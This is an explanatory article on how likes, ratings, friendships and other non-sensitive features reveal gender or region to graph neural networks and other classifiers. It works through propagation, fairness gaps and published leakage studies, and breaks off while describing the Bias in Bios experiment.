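# How non-sensitive features reveal protected traits to graph models and lead to unfair predictions

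## What a graph model learns from and how unequal predictions are measured

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that uses recorded facts about the members of a network, and the connections between them, to make predictions about those members. Typical uses are fraud detection in payment networks, recommendation and social media analysis. When the members are people, the predictions can differ between men and women, or between residents of two regions, even if the model was never given anyone's gender or region. Hobbies, likes and friendships often carry much of the same information, and a model can learn it from them during training.

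### Nodes, edges, features and labels

In a graph of a social network, each person is a node and each friendship is an edge. The recorded facts about a person (hobbies, pages liked, hours of activity) are that node's features, stored as a row of numbers. The label is what the model has to predict.

Suppose a social network wants to show job adverts to users who work in IT, but only a few hundred users have filled in their field of work. A model trains on those few hundred and then predicts the field of work for everyone else. Dai and Wang (2021) set up a similar task in *Say No to the Discrimination*, using profiles from Pokec, a Slovak social network.

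The model can learn from so few labels because it also uses the features and friendships of all the users who left the field blank. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), now the standard simple GNN. They tested it on networks of scientific papers, training it with labels for only 20 papers per subject, but with the text features of every paper and all the citations between them.

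### One step of propagation

What a GCN does with the edges is mostly averaging. Take a user, Jana, who has not liked a certain hockey club's page, so her value for that feature is 0. She has three friends, with values 1, 1 and 0. Averaging over Jana and her friends gives (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and from here on the model works with 0.5 in place of her own 0. The same happens to every feature of every user at once. This step is propagation, also called message passing. For a user *i* with *d* friends, in its simplest form, it is

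$$\bar{h}_i = \frac{1}{d_i+1}\Big(h_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j\Big)$$

where $h_i$ is the user's row of numbers and $N(i)$ is the set of friends. A learned weighting follows:

$$h_i' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W\bar{h}_i)$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights, and ReLU simply replaces negative results with zero. Training consists of comparing the model's predictions with the known labels and adjusting $W$ to reduce the errors. The averaging has nothing in it to adjust, since the edges fix it in advance. (The published GCN also scales each friend's contribution down if that friend has many connections. When everyone has the same number of friends, the two formulas agree.)

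Stacking two such layers brings in the features of friends of friends. Without the averaging, a GCN becomes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that looks at each person's own features and ignores the edges. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* that the averaging is the only difference between the two models. They also removed the nonlinear steps between layers, leaving repeated averaging followed by logistic regression, and got accuracy comparable to the full GCN on citation and social network benchmarks. So most of the benefit of a GCN seems to come from the averaging.

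This makes the MLP useful as a control. If an MLP and a GCN train on the same features and labels, and the GCN's predictions differ more between groups, the edges are probably the cause. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) includes an MLP for this reason and notes that earlier work did not always do so. The control is imperfect because edges usually change accuracy as well.

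### Why deleting the column does not delete the information

A sensitive attribute is a protected trait, such as gender, race, age or region, by which researchers compare groups. Everything else on record is a non-sensitive feature. A proxy is a non-sensitive feature, or a combination of them, that is statistically associated with the sensitive attribute. Leakage means that information about the sensitive attribute can still be recovered from the features, or from a model's internal representations, after the attribute itself is removed.

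"Fairness through blindness", or "fairness through unawareness", is the idea that a model cannot discriminate by a trait it is not given. Computer scientists rejected this idea early. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) argued that months or years of online activity can reveal a person's group membership many times over, in forms that nobody has noticed. For example, deleting the Facebook fields for a user's sex and for whom the user is interested in would almost surely not hide homosexuality. They cited an informal 2009 study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends, rather than from his own profile.

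A single proxy can be very weak. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which at the time had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A visit to Pinterest is nearly useless by itself for guessing gender, but a browsing history contains many such proxies.

If a feature follows a bell curve in two groups of equal size and the group averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the best guess of a person's group from that feature is right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. If several such features are independent within each group, the separation between the groups grows with the square root of the number of features, so 25 features give 69 percent accuracy and 100 give 84 percent. Real likes and hobbies overlap a lot in what they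 reveal, so accuracy usually rises more slowly, but researchers have inferred gender from likes with good accuracy.

Checking columns one at a time and deleting suspicious ones therefore offers little protection, since no single column in the example looks suspicious. A graph also has the second channel that the 2009 study used, its connections. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes this as the graph-specific part of the fairness problem, in which a model can reconstruct the sensitive attribute from connections that correlate with it.

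### Two gaps and a third in the data

Whether any of this harms anyone depends on the predictions. Most research on GNNs reports the same two measures, and *Graph Learning* (2025), another survey, still presents them as the usual ones. Write $s$ for a person's group (0 or 1) and $p_s$ for the share of group $s$ that gets a positive prediction. The statistical parity gap is the difference between the two shares:

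$$\Delta_{SP} = |p_0 - p_1|$$

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, counted only among people whose true label is positive. If $q_s$ is the share of those people in group $s$ who get a positive prediction, then

$$\Delta_{EO} = |q_0 - q_1|$$

Both are in percentage points, and zero means no gap. The bars make the result positive either way, so neither number shows which group came off worse. For the IT example, with invented counts for users in two regions:

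| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 100 |
| Users who work in IT | 50 | 30 |
| IT workers whom the model predicts to be in IT | 45 | 24 |
| Other users whom the model predicts to be in IT | 5 | 4 |
| All users whom the model predicts to be in IT | 50 | 28 |

The model predicts IT for 50 percent of users in the East and 28 percent in the West, so ΔSP is 22 points. Among people who work in IT, it correctly identifies 45 of 50 in the East (90 percent) and 24 of 30 in the West (80 percent), so ΔEO is 10 points. An IT worker in the West is therefore twice as likely to miss the job adverts as one in the East. ΔEO is calculated from fewer people than ΔSP. Because the West has only 30 IT workers, changing the prediction for one of them moves ΔEO by more than three points.

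The second row of the table has a gap of its own, 50 percent against 30. This is the label gap, the difference between the groups in the share of positive true labels. It was there before anyone trained a model, and it feeds straight into ΔSP. Suppose the model were equally good in both regions, finding 90 percent of IT workers and wrongly flagging 10 percent of everyone else. It would then flag 45 + 5 = 50 users in the East and 27 + 7 = 34 in the West. ΔEO is now zero, but ΔSP is still 16 points. In general, if a model finds a share $t$ of the true positives and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, and both shares are the same in the two groups, then

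$$\Delta_{SP} = |t - f| \times \text{label gap}$$

which here is 0.8 × 20 = 16. That is how a model can have a large ΔSP and a small ΔEO. A model that made no mistakes at all would have a ΔSP of 20, the full label gap.

A main objection to statistical parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) is that it rules out the perfect predictor whenever the label and the group are correlated. The paper proposes equal opportunity partly because a perfect predictor always satisfies it. On this view, ΔSP means little until it is compared with the label gap. In the table, ΔSP is 22 and the label gap is 20, so most of the difference was already in the labels and the model widened it by 2.

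The objection assumes that the labels can be trusted. If employers in the West have kept people out of IT jobs, then the 30 percent is a product of discrimination, and a model can have a ΔEO of zero and still reproduce that discrimination. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a review, recommends statistical parity where the label comes from a flawed or biased measurement, but warns that it misleads where the underlying rates really do differ. *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (Loveland, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) keeps both measures for much the same reason. The choice between them depends on where the labels came from, which can't be determined from the counts alone.

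Both measures can also be zero when a model wrongly flags people in one group more often than in the other. Suppose the model finds 27 of the 30 IT workers in the West and wrongly flags 23 other people there, while its predictions for the East stay the same. It now predicts IT for half of each region and finds 90 percent of the IT workers in each, so ΔSP and ΔEO are both zero. Yet it wrongly flags about a third of the people in the West who do not work in IT, compared with a tenth in the East. Hardt and colleagues defined a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which also compares these false positives, but GNN papers mostly report the two simpler gaps.

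### From a hobby to a gap

Non-sensitive features produce unequal predictions in this way only if they encode the protected trait and training gives that encoding some weight. Propagation then strengthens or weakens the encoding. Researchers can test each of these steps separately.

To test the encoding, researchers can delete the sensitive column, train a second model to predict it from the remaining data, and check whether that model does better than always guessing the larger group. A better score shows that the remaining data leaks the sensitive attribute, but not that the original model, which predicts IT, uses the leaked information.

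Whether it does depends largely on the label gap. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce errors on the labels. In the example, someone who knows nothing about a user should put the chance of IT work at 40 percent, and someone who knows the region should say 50 or 30. Region is useful, so a proxy for region is useful too, and training will tend to give it weight. *Classification* imagines a start-up that predicts income from DNA. The model ends up relying on ancestry, which nobody asked it to do, because ancestry correlates with income in some countries and so improves accuracy. If both regions had the same share of IT workers, a hobby that was related to IT only through region would be worthless to the model, and with enough labels its weight should end up near zero. (With a few hundred labels it may not, just by chance.)

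Some features are hard to deal with because they are relevant to the prediction but also reveal a protected trait. A computing degree, for example, predicts IT work among both men and women, but it is also a proxy for gender. The usual test is to mask the feature, by removing it or setting it to zero before training, and measure how much accuracy and the gaps between groups fall. If both fall, the feature probably helped predict the outcome and also acted as a proxy for the trait.

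The effect of propagation depends on who is friends with whom. Sensitive homophily is the share of edges that join two people with the same sensitive attribute. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, write it as

$$\epsilon_{sens} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E} \mathbb{1}(s_i = s_j)$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for a matching pair and 0 otherwise. With two groups of equal size and friendships made at random, it would be about 0.5. With a 70 to 30 split it would be 0.58, so the number needs reading against the group sizes.

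Averaging each person's features with those of their friends can make two groups easier or harder to tell apart, depending on how many friends come from the person's own group. Averaging pulls the group averages towards each other, because some friends belong to the other group, but it also shrinks the random variation between individuals. Suppose everyone has eight friends, seven of them from their own group. Each average then covers nine people, eight from one group and one from the other, so the distance between the group averages falls to 7/9 of what it was. The random spread falls to a third, so the groups are 2.3 times as far apart relative to the spread as they were before. If only four of the eight friends come from the same group, the distance falls to a ninth, and the groups are a third as far apart relative to the spread. With five, the relative distance stays the same.

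The hundred weak features above gave 84 percent accuracy in guessing the group. One round of averaging would raise that accuracy to 99 percent in the first network and lower it to 63 percent in the second.

Jiang and colleagues prove a condition of the same form for randomly generated networks. Leakage increases if the fraction of the distance that remains after averaging, squared and multiplied by the number of people in each average, exceeds one. Larger and denser networks meet this condition more easily. The theorem concerns how much the averaged features can reveal, not ΔSP, which also depends on the weight the model learns to give them. It also treats the network as uniform. Loveland and colleagues stress that even when the overall share of same-group friendships is high, many people may have friends mostly from the other group, and for them averaging works in the opposite direction.

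Propagation can also change which features are proxies. A feature with little correlation to the sensitive attribute in the raw data can become strongly correlated with it after averaging. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "leakage" for this case. Someone who uses the raw data to choose which features to mask can therefore miss some that matter most to a GCN.

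## Gender inferred from likes, film ratings and playlists

A model can guess a person's gender far better than chance from ordinary records, such as the pages they like or the films they rate, even with no information about their friendships. The best-known measurement is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), which used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles through an application called myPersonality. The data included their Likes, clicks of approval for anything from a restaurant to a musician. The dataset covered 55,814 different items, and the average volunteer had liked 170 of them.

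The researchers arranged the Likes in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, with 1 for a Like and 0 otherwise. They used singular value decomposition, which merges columns that tend to go together, to reduce each user's row to 100 summary scores. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then predicted gender from those scores. They trained it on nine tenths of the users and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times so that each user was tested once. They checked the predictions against the gender stated on users' profiles. Of the 57,505 users who had stated one, 62 percent were women.

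The study reports that the model classified men and women correctly in 93 percent of cases, which is easy to misread as the share of users whose gender the model got right. The figure is an AUC, or area under the curve. Given one randomly chosen man and one randomly chosen woman, the model gives the woman the higher score for being female 93 percent of the time. Guessing about one person at a time is harder, because there is nobody to compare them with. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width in two groups of equal size, then

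$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the group averages in standard deviations and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. An AUC of 0.93 gives a $d$ of about 2.1 and an accuracy of about 85 percent. (A later study of faces and politics, *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, makes the same conversion, from an AUC of 72 percent to a distance of 0.83.) So 85 percent is the fairer number to remember, and it is still high.

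This kind of inference depends very little on obvious Likes, and sexual orientation is the clearest example in the study. Fewer than 5 percent of the users whom the researchers classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model had to rely on popular items such as Britney Spears or *Desperate Housewives*, each only moderately informative. The researchers also made predictions from random subsets of Likes for 500 users who had at least 300 each. A single random Like gave some accuracy, and each further Like improved accuracy by less than the one before.

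### Why many weak proxies add up

Suppose 10 percent of women and 7 percent of men like a certain page. The difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation of that column, and anyone who guesses gender from this page alone will be right about 52 percent of the time. As in the earlier example of a hundred weak features, the separation grows with the square root of the number of traces, because chance differences between individuals partly cancel. If each of $k$ traces separates the groups by $\delta$ standard deviations and they are independent within each group, the accuracy formula above becomes

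$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{k}}{2}\right)$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, that is 69 percent for 100 traces and 84 percent for 400. The square root also explains part of the diminishing returns in the Facebook data, because doubling the separation takes four times as many traces.

Real traces overlap, since someone who likes one page about a football league will probably like several. If every pair of traces has the same correlation $\rho$ within each gender, and all of them point in the same direction, then $k$ traces carry only as much information as

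$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This number can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many traces there are. The effect on accuracy is large even for correlations that look negligible:

| Traces (δ = 0.1) | Independent | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 69% | 64% | 58% |
| 400 | 84% | 67% | 59% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% | 59% |

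Correlation between traces can also be harmless or even helpful. For example, Likes correlate when some people click on more things than others. If half the traces are more common among women and half among men, a model can subtract one half from the other, which cancels out differences in how much people click. With 100 traces and a correlation of 0.05, this raises accuracy from 58 percent back to about 70.

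Reaching the separation of 2.1 standard deviations in the Facebook data would take about 440 independent traces with a $\delta$ of 0.1. If the traces had a correlation of 0.01 with one another and all pointed the same way, no number of them would be enough. Real Likes must therefore include some stronger proxies or correlations that a model can cancel, and they probably include both.

### Film ratings

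A year before the Facebook study, Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012) asked in *BlurMe* whether a recommender system could infer the gender of users who had not stated it. The only features were film ratings, and the training labels came from a fairly small number of users who had disclosed their gender. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019), who returned to the method, give the accuracy of its logistic regression as 80.2 percent. In a follow-up, *Recommending with an Agenda*, Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) studied a recommender that chooses which films to ask a user about, which makes sense only if some films are more informative than others.

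Accuracy has not changed much since. In *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested four standard classifiers on two public datasets. MovieLens 1M has about a million ratings from 6,040 users, an average of 166 per user. Yahoo!Movie has 7,637 users but an average of only 27 ratings per user. The MovieLens users joined the site in 2000, so their data are much older than the study.

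More than 70 percent of the users in both datasets are men, so a program that always answered "male" would already be right more than 70 percent of the time. An accuracy of 80 percent looks modest beside that. But the constant answer is wrong about every woman, and the classifiers were not. The researchers had increased the penalty for mistakes about women to make up for their smaller number. For logistic regression on the ratings alone, one split into training and test users gave these results:

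| | MovieLens 1M | Yahoo!Movie |
|---|---|---|
| Correct if the answer is always "male" | 71.7% | 71.1% |
| Correct overall | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| Correct among men | 78.8% | 77.1% |
| Correct among women | 81.3% | 69.4% |

Averaged over the two genders, the classifier's accuracy is 80 percent on MovieLens and 73 percent on Yahoo!Movie, compared with 50 percent for chance. These averages are the better measure of leakage because they do not depend on the proportion of men in the data. The lower figure for Yahoo!Movie is consistent with its shorter rating histories, although the two sites differ in other ways too.

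Roy and colleagues also examined how much of this comes from familiar stereotypes about genres. In their survey of 630 people, respondents who strongly liked action, adventure, comedy, crime, horror or war films were more likely to be men, while those who strongly liked animation, drama, family or romance films were more likely to be women. They then gave each user in the film datasets two extra scores, one for each list of genres. In ten-fold cross-validation, the scores raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points, to between 78 and 82 percent.

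The paper also claims that about three quarters of users rate films in line with the stereotypes, which is only slightly more than the share of users who are men. It counts a user as matching if their score for their own gender's genres is at least as high as their score for the other gender's. If every user scored the "male" genres higher, all the men would match, which is 71.7 percent of users in MovieLens and 71.1 percent in Yahoo!Movie. The reported figures are 74.5 and 72.5 percent. Genre totals alone therefore seem to reveal little about gender, and most of the classifier's accuracy must come from the particular films. Someone who looked for stereotyped genres and removed them would have missed most of the leakage.

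### Playlists

Music gives a weaker result for gender, from a much smaller sample. *From Beats to Breaches* (Cecconello, Conti and colleagues, 2026) used public Spotify playlists from 739 people, about 14 each. It described each playlist with 111 numbers covering its genres, the tempo and loudness of its songs, and the popularity of its artists, among other features. The best method for gender combined all of a user's playlists and linked playlists that shared a song, so its network connected playlists rather than friends.

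The study measures success by macro F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of the model's guesses that are correct with the share of actual members that the model finds, and macro F1 is the unweighted average across categories. The score for gender was 0.50, against 0.27 for a random classifier, so the playlists carry information about gender. A score of 0.50 does not mean that the model was right about half the users, and it cannot be compared with the film accuracies, because what counts as a good F1 depends on the number and size of the categories. Age was easier to predict relative to chance (0.38 against 0.06), and country was still hard to predict in absolute terms (0.18 against 0.04).

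The model was trained on only 739 users, so the result is more useful as evidence that playlists leak information about gender than as an estimate of how much they leak. With so little data, a model has little chance to learn thousands of small associations between artists and gender, and the Facebook study's accuracy came from many small associations of this kind. A model trained on a million users might infer gender considerably more accurately from the same playlists.

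### What happens when people hide the most revealing Likes

If a few Likes carried most of the information, hiding them would be an easy remedy. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) tested this on a larger set of myPersonality users in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, and called the hiding "cloaking". For gender, they had 164,285 users with an average of 209 Likes. They rebuilt the model of Kosinski and colleagues, ranked everyone by their score for being female, and treated the top tenth as the people an advertiser would target. They then removed Likes from each of these profiles, each time the one with the largest effect on the score, until the user fell out of the top tenth.

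This took about 10 Likes on average, or roughly 5 percent of a typical profile. For users whom the model had wrongly placed in the top tenth, 5 or 6 were enough. Across all 23 traits, including religion, smoking and intelligence, the average was 7.5 Likes.

However, a model can still infer the gender of a user who has fallen out of the top tenth. About 62 percent of the users were women, so someone just below the cutoff still ranked among those most likely to be female, and a model that had to choose a gender would almost certainly still classify her as a woman. The experiment measures how easily a person can avoid one advertising audience. It does not measure how many Likes she would have to hide before the model's prediction became truly uncertain, though the number must be more than ten.

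The number also depends heavily on the model. With naive Bayes, a simple method that treats every Like as separate evidence, users had to hide 321 Likes on average to leave the "female" group. That is more than the average user has, so this model's top tenth must be mostly people with very long lists. Because ten Likes for closely related pages count as ten separate clues, these users' scores are so high that hiding a few Likes hardly matters. Chen and colleagues point out that a firm could make cloaking much harder just by choosing a different model, perhaps with a small loss of accuracy.

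These results do not directly apply to a developer who deletes the most revealing columns from a dataset. In the experiment, each user hid a set of ten Likes that could differ from other users', and the model stayed fixed. A developer deletes the same columns for everyone and then trains a model on the rest, and that model can rely more on other Likes that correlate with the deleted ones.

Even without such substitutes, deleting the strongest proxies can leave gender easy to guess. If the traces are independent, their squared separations add up: $d^2 = \delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_k^2$. Suppose that ten traces each separate men from women by half a standard deviation, and another 390 by a tenth. A guess based on all 400 is correct 90 percent of the time. Deleting the ten strong ones lowers this to 84 percent. If all 400 had been equally weak, deleting ten would have lowered accuracy by less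 than half a percentage point. Deletion works well only if there are few strong proxies and the rest are also few or nearly useless.

In the playlist study, Cecconello and colleagues removed the features that Spotify calculates for songs, such as danceability, tempo and loudness, and the accuracy of their inferences hardly changed. Adding misleading playlists had more effect. One per profile lowered the score for gender from 0.50 to 0.37, and four lowered it to 0.36, still above the random baseline of 0.27. *BlurMe* had taken the same approach with films, adding ratings typical of the other gender. The added playlists worked well partly because Cecconello and colleagues chose them with full knowledge of the model they wanted to mislead. A model trained afterwards on the altered profiles could well recover some of the lost accuracy.

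### Combining friends and behaviour

All the studies discussed so far infer traits from what people like, rate or listen to. Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, compared such records with friendships as sources for inferring traits, then combined the two. They inferred users' fields of study, employers and cities of residence, but not gender, so their results show how the two sources combine, not how well either would reveal a protected trait.

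Gong and Liu used data from 1.1 million users of Google+, a social network that Google launched in 2011, with 5.3 million friendships. Their behavioural data consisted of 3.6 million reviews of apps, films, books and other items on Google Play, the company's online shop. They combined the data into one network that links people to their friends, the items they reviewed and the attributes they had stated. To infer a user's missing attribute, the method starts from that user and spreads a fixed number of votes among people with similar friends, reviews or attributes. It then passes each person's votes to the attributes that person stated, and predicts the attribute with the most votes.

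The tests used about 1,050 users at a time and measured precision, which with one guess per user is the share of users guessed correctly. Combining both sources raised precision by 0.07 over the best method that used only friends, and by 0.22 over the best that used only behaviour (reviews). Together with the relative gains the paper also reports, these figures imply a precision of roughly 0.43 for both sources, 0.36 for friends, 0.21 for reviews and 0.07 for random guessing. Friends were therefore much more informative than reviews, but reviews still added some information that friends did not supply.

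The method of combining the sources mattered a great deal. When Gong and Liu simply placed the friend columns next to the review columns and trained a logistic regression, precision was 0.17 lower than with their own method, and so lower than with friends alone. A basic model can thus miss information that a better one would find. The star ratings added little, since a model given only the items a person had reviewed did about as well as one also given the scores.

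The advantage of friends probably depends on the attribute. People often meet at work, at university or in the city where they live, so their friends reveal their employer or city. The same may not be true of gender, which friends of friends predict better than friends do on some networks. The test users were also unusual because they had filled in their profiles and reviewed at least five items, whereas only a third of all users had reviewed anything.

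### What inferability implies for other predictions

Inferring gender from Likes can in itself harm people's privacy. Kosinski and colleagues mention an American retailer that predicted customers' pregnancies from their shopping and sent them targeted offers, which could expose a pregnancy to the customer's family. But a model that uses the same Likes to predict something else, such as who works in IT, may make little use of what they reveal about gender.

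Leakage does set a limit on how large the statistical parity gap can get. Take any model that gives yes-or-no predictions from a set of features, and suppose it answers yes for a share $p_m$ of men and a smaller share $p_w$ of women. Someone could use those answers to guess gender, reading every yes as "man" and every no as "woman". The guess would be right for $p_m$ of the men and $1-p_w$ of the women, which averages to $(1 + \Delta_{SP})/2$. If no method can guess gender from these features with an average accuracy above $a$, it follows that

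$$\Delta_{SP} \le 2a - 1$$

At an average accuracy of 54 percent, the gap cannot exceed 8 points. For the MovieLens ratings, where logistic regression reached 80 percent, a gap of 60 points is possible. Using the gender classifier's output to decide who sees a job advert would produce that gap. The formula uses the best achievable accuracy, but an experiment shows only what one method achieved, so a poor result does not prove that the gap must be small.

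The label gap largely determines how close a model comes to the limit, as it did with region and IT work. In the survey by Roy and colleagues, the odds of being a man were almost five times as high for people who strongly liked war films as for people who did not like them at all but otherwise had the same tastes. Using ratings that also reveal gender is therefore likely to help a model predict who will enjoy a war film.

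## Occupation predicted from tweets and biographies with gender left out

A few numbers determine how far a proxy for gender can shift predictions about people's jobs. If the proxy is a single hobby, the shift is simple enough to calculate by hand.

### One hobby and two scores

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, half of the men and 16 percent of the women work in computing. A certain hobby is twice as common among the men, but men with the hobby are just as likely to work in computing as men without it, and the same is true of the women.

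| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Work in computing | 500 | 160 | 660 |
| Have the hobby | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Have the hobby and work in computing | 300 | 48 | 348 |

A model whose only input is the hobby can learn only two scores. Of the 900 people with the hobby, 348 work in computing, so the model gives each of the 900 a score of 38.7 percent. Of the 1,100 people without it, 312 work in computing, so each of the 1,100 gets 28.4 percent. Both scores are correct as averages, but the first is higher only because two thirds of the people with the hobby are men, compared with 36 percent of those without it.

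The average score is 34.55 percent for men and 31.45 percent for women, a gap of only 3.1 points. But if an employer pays to show a job advert to the 900 people with the highest scores, it goes to everyone with the hobby. That is 60 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women, so ΔSP is 30 points. ΔEO is also 30 points, because the advert reaches 300 of the 500 men who work in computing and only 48 of the 160 women who do.

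The gaps depend on the cut-off. At the usual default of 50 percent, nobody would get the advert and both gaps would be zero. At any cut-off between the two scores, the gap reaches the limit from the previous section, $2a-1$. Gender can be predicted from the hobby alone with an average accuracy of 65 percent, so that limit is 30 points.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) showed a closely related link, that any decision that breaks the 80 percent rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also reveals the protected attribute to some degree. The rule says that one group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the other's. In the example, the women's rate is half the men's, which breaks the rule.

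### How much of the label gap reaches the scores

The gap of 3.1 points follows from a general rule. Let $r_m$ and $r_w$ be the shares of men and women who work in computing, and let $g(x)$ be the probability that a person with features $x$ is a man. If the features predict the job only through gender, the best possible score is

$$s(x) = r_w + (r_m - r_w)\,g(x)$$

For people with the hobby, this gives 16 + 34 × 2/3 = 38.7 percent. The predicted chance of working in computing is therefore a rescaled estimate of the chance of being a man, so ranking people by either one gives the same order.

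The gap in mean scores is therefore the label gap, $r_m - r_w$, multiplied by the difference between the average of $g$ among men and its average among women. Let $p$ be the share of men in the population. Among people with the same value of $g$, a fraction $g$ are men, so the average among men is $E[g^2]/p$ and the average among women is $(p - E[g^2])/(1-p)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

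$$R = \frac{E[g^2]-p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{p(1-p)}$$

The denominator is the variance of gender itself, coded as 1 for men and 0 for women. $R$ is thus the share of gender's variance that someone can recover from the features. It is 0 if they reveal nothing about gender and 1 if they reveal it completely. The rule is then

$$\text{gap in mean scores} = R \times \text{label gap}$$

For the hobby, $g$ is 0.667 for 900 people and 0.364 for 1,100. The variance of $g$ is 0.0227 and the variance of gender is 0.25, so their ratio $R$ is 1/11. Multiplying the label gap of 34 points by $R$ gives 3.1 points.

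Medical statisticians use the same identity to judge risk models. Gleiss (2025), in *Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency*, gives the example of a model that used age to predict the risk of dying in hospital for 578 Covid-19 patients. The average predicted risk was 0.331 among those who died and 0.115 among those who survived. The difference, 0.22, is close to the share of variation in deaths that age explained, 0.23. $R$ is the same share with gender as the outcome instead of death.

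Studies usually report how often a method guesses gender correctly, and seldom report $R$. With two groups of equal size, the best achievable accuracy $a$ still confines $R$ to a range:

$$(2a-1)^2 \le R \le 2a-1$$

(To see this, let $u = |2g-1|$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Then $2a-1$ is the average of $u$, and $R$ is the average of $u^2$.) At an accuracy of 65 percent, between 9 and 30 percent of a label gap reaches the mean scores, and at 80 percent, between 36 and 60 percent does. Almost the whole gap reaches them only if gender is almost completely recoverable.

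Leaving gender out changes nothing if it can be calculated exactly from the other features. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) point out that any rule that uses gender can then be rewritten to use only those features. They argue that the rewritten rule should be no less legally suspect than the original.

### A relevant hobby and a biased label

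So far the hobby has been irrelevant to the job, so it is easy to argue against using it. Suppose instead that the hobby is building computers. Among men, 60 percent of those with the hobby and 35 percent of those without it work in computing. Among women, the figures are 30 and 10 percent. In total, 500 men and 160 women still work in computing.

| | Irrelevant hobby | Relevant hobby |
|---|---|---|
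| Score with the hobby | 38.7% | 50.0% |
| Score without the hobby | 28.4% | 19.1% |
| Gap in mean scores | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| ΔSP with the cut-off between the scores | 30 | 30 |
| ΔEO with the same cut-off | 30 | 16 |

ΔSP is unchanged because the same people get the advert. But the advert now reaches 72 percent of the men in computing and 56 percent of the women in computing, so ΔEO has fallen by almost half. The gap in mean scores has tripled to 9.3 points. Of these, 3.1 still come through gender, as the rule requires, and the other 6.2 arise because people with the hobby are more likely than others of their own gender to work in computing.

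Even a relevant hobby gets too much weight when gender is left out. Having the hobby raises the score by 31 points, but it raises the chance of working in computing by only 25 points among men and 20 among women. The excess comes from the hobby standing in for gender. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) propose a way to eliminate this proxy effect for contentious variables such as postcodes and credit scores, while losing less accuracy than if the variables were banned outright.

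*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) defines a proxy as a part of a model that correlates closely with the protected attribute and has a causal influence on the model's output. These two criteria can't distinguish the two versions of the hobby, because in both it has a correlation of 0.3 with gender and fully determines the score. Comparing ΔSP with ΔEO is more informative. If features predict the job only through gender, the two gaps are equal at every cut-off, because the predictions are unrelated to the job within each gender. If instead men and women in the same job have the same features, ΔEO is zero and ΔSP comes only from the label gap. Real data should fall between these two cases.

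All this accepts the labels as given. Suppose that 500 of the men and 500 of the women were equally qualified for computing, but employers hired all 500 of the men and only 160 of the women. The labels would be the same as before, so the model would learn the same scores. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would have a ΔEO of zero, but it would identify all of the qualified men and only 32 percent of the qualified women.

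Amazon abandoned a recruitment model with this kind of problem. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) reports that the model's training data came from years of mostly male hiring, and that it marked down CVs containing terms associated with women.

### Biographies without names and pronouns

Text contains far more potential proxies than a list of hobbies. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) is the classic test of what remains after the obvious ones are removed. The researchers collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations from professor to rapper. They cut the first sentence of each biography, which states the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. One classifier recorded only which words appeared in a biography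 (a "bag of words"), another averaged numerical vectors representing the words, and a third was a neural network that processed the words in order.

The researchers trained each classifier twice, once on the full text and once after "scrubbing" it, which meant deleting the person's first name and eleven words such as *she*, *his* and *mr*. Everything else stayed, including mentions of husbands and women's colleges.

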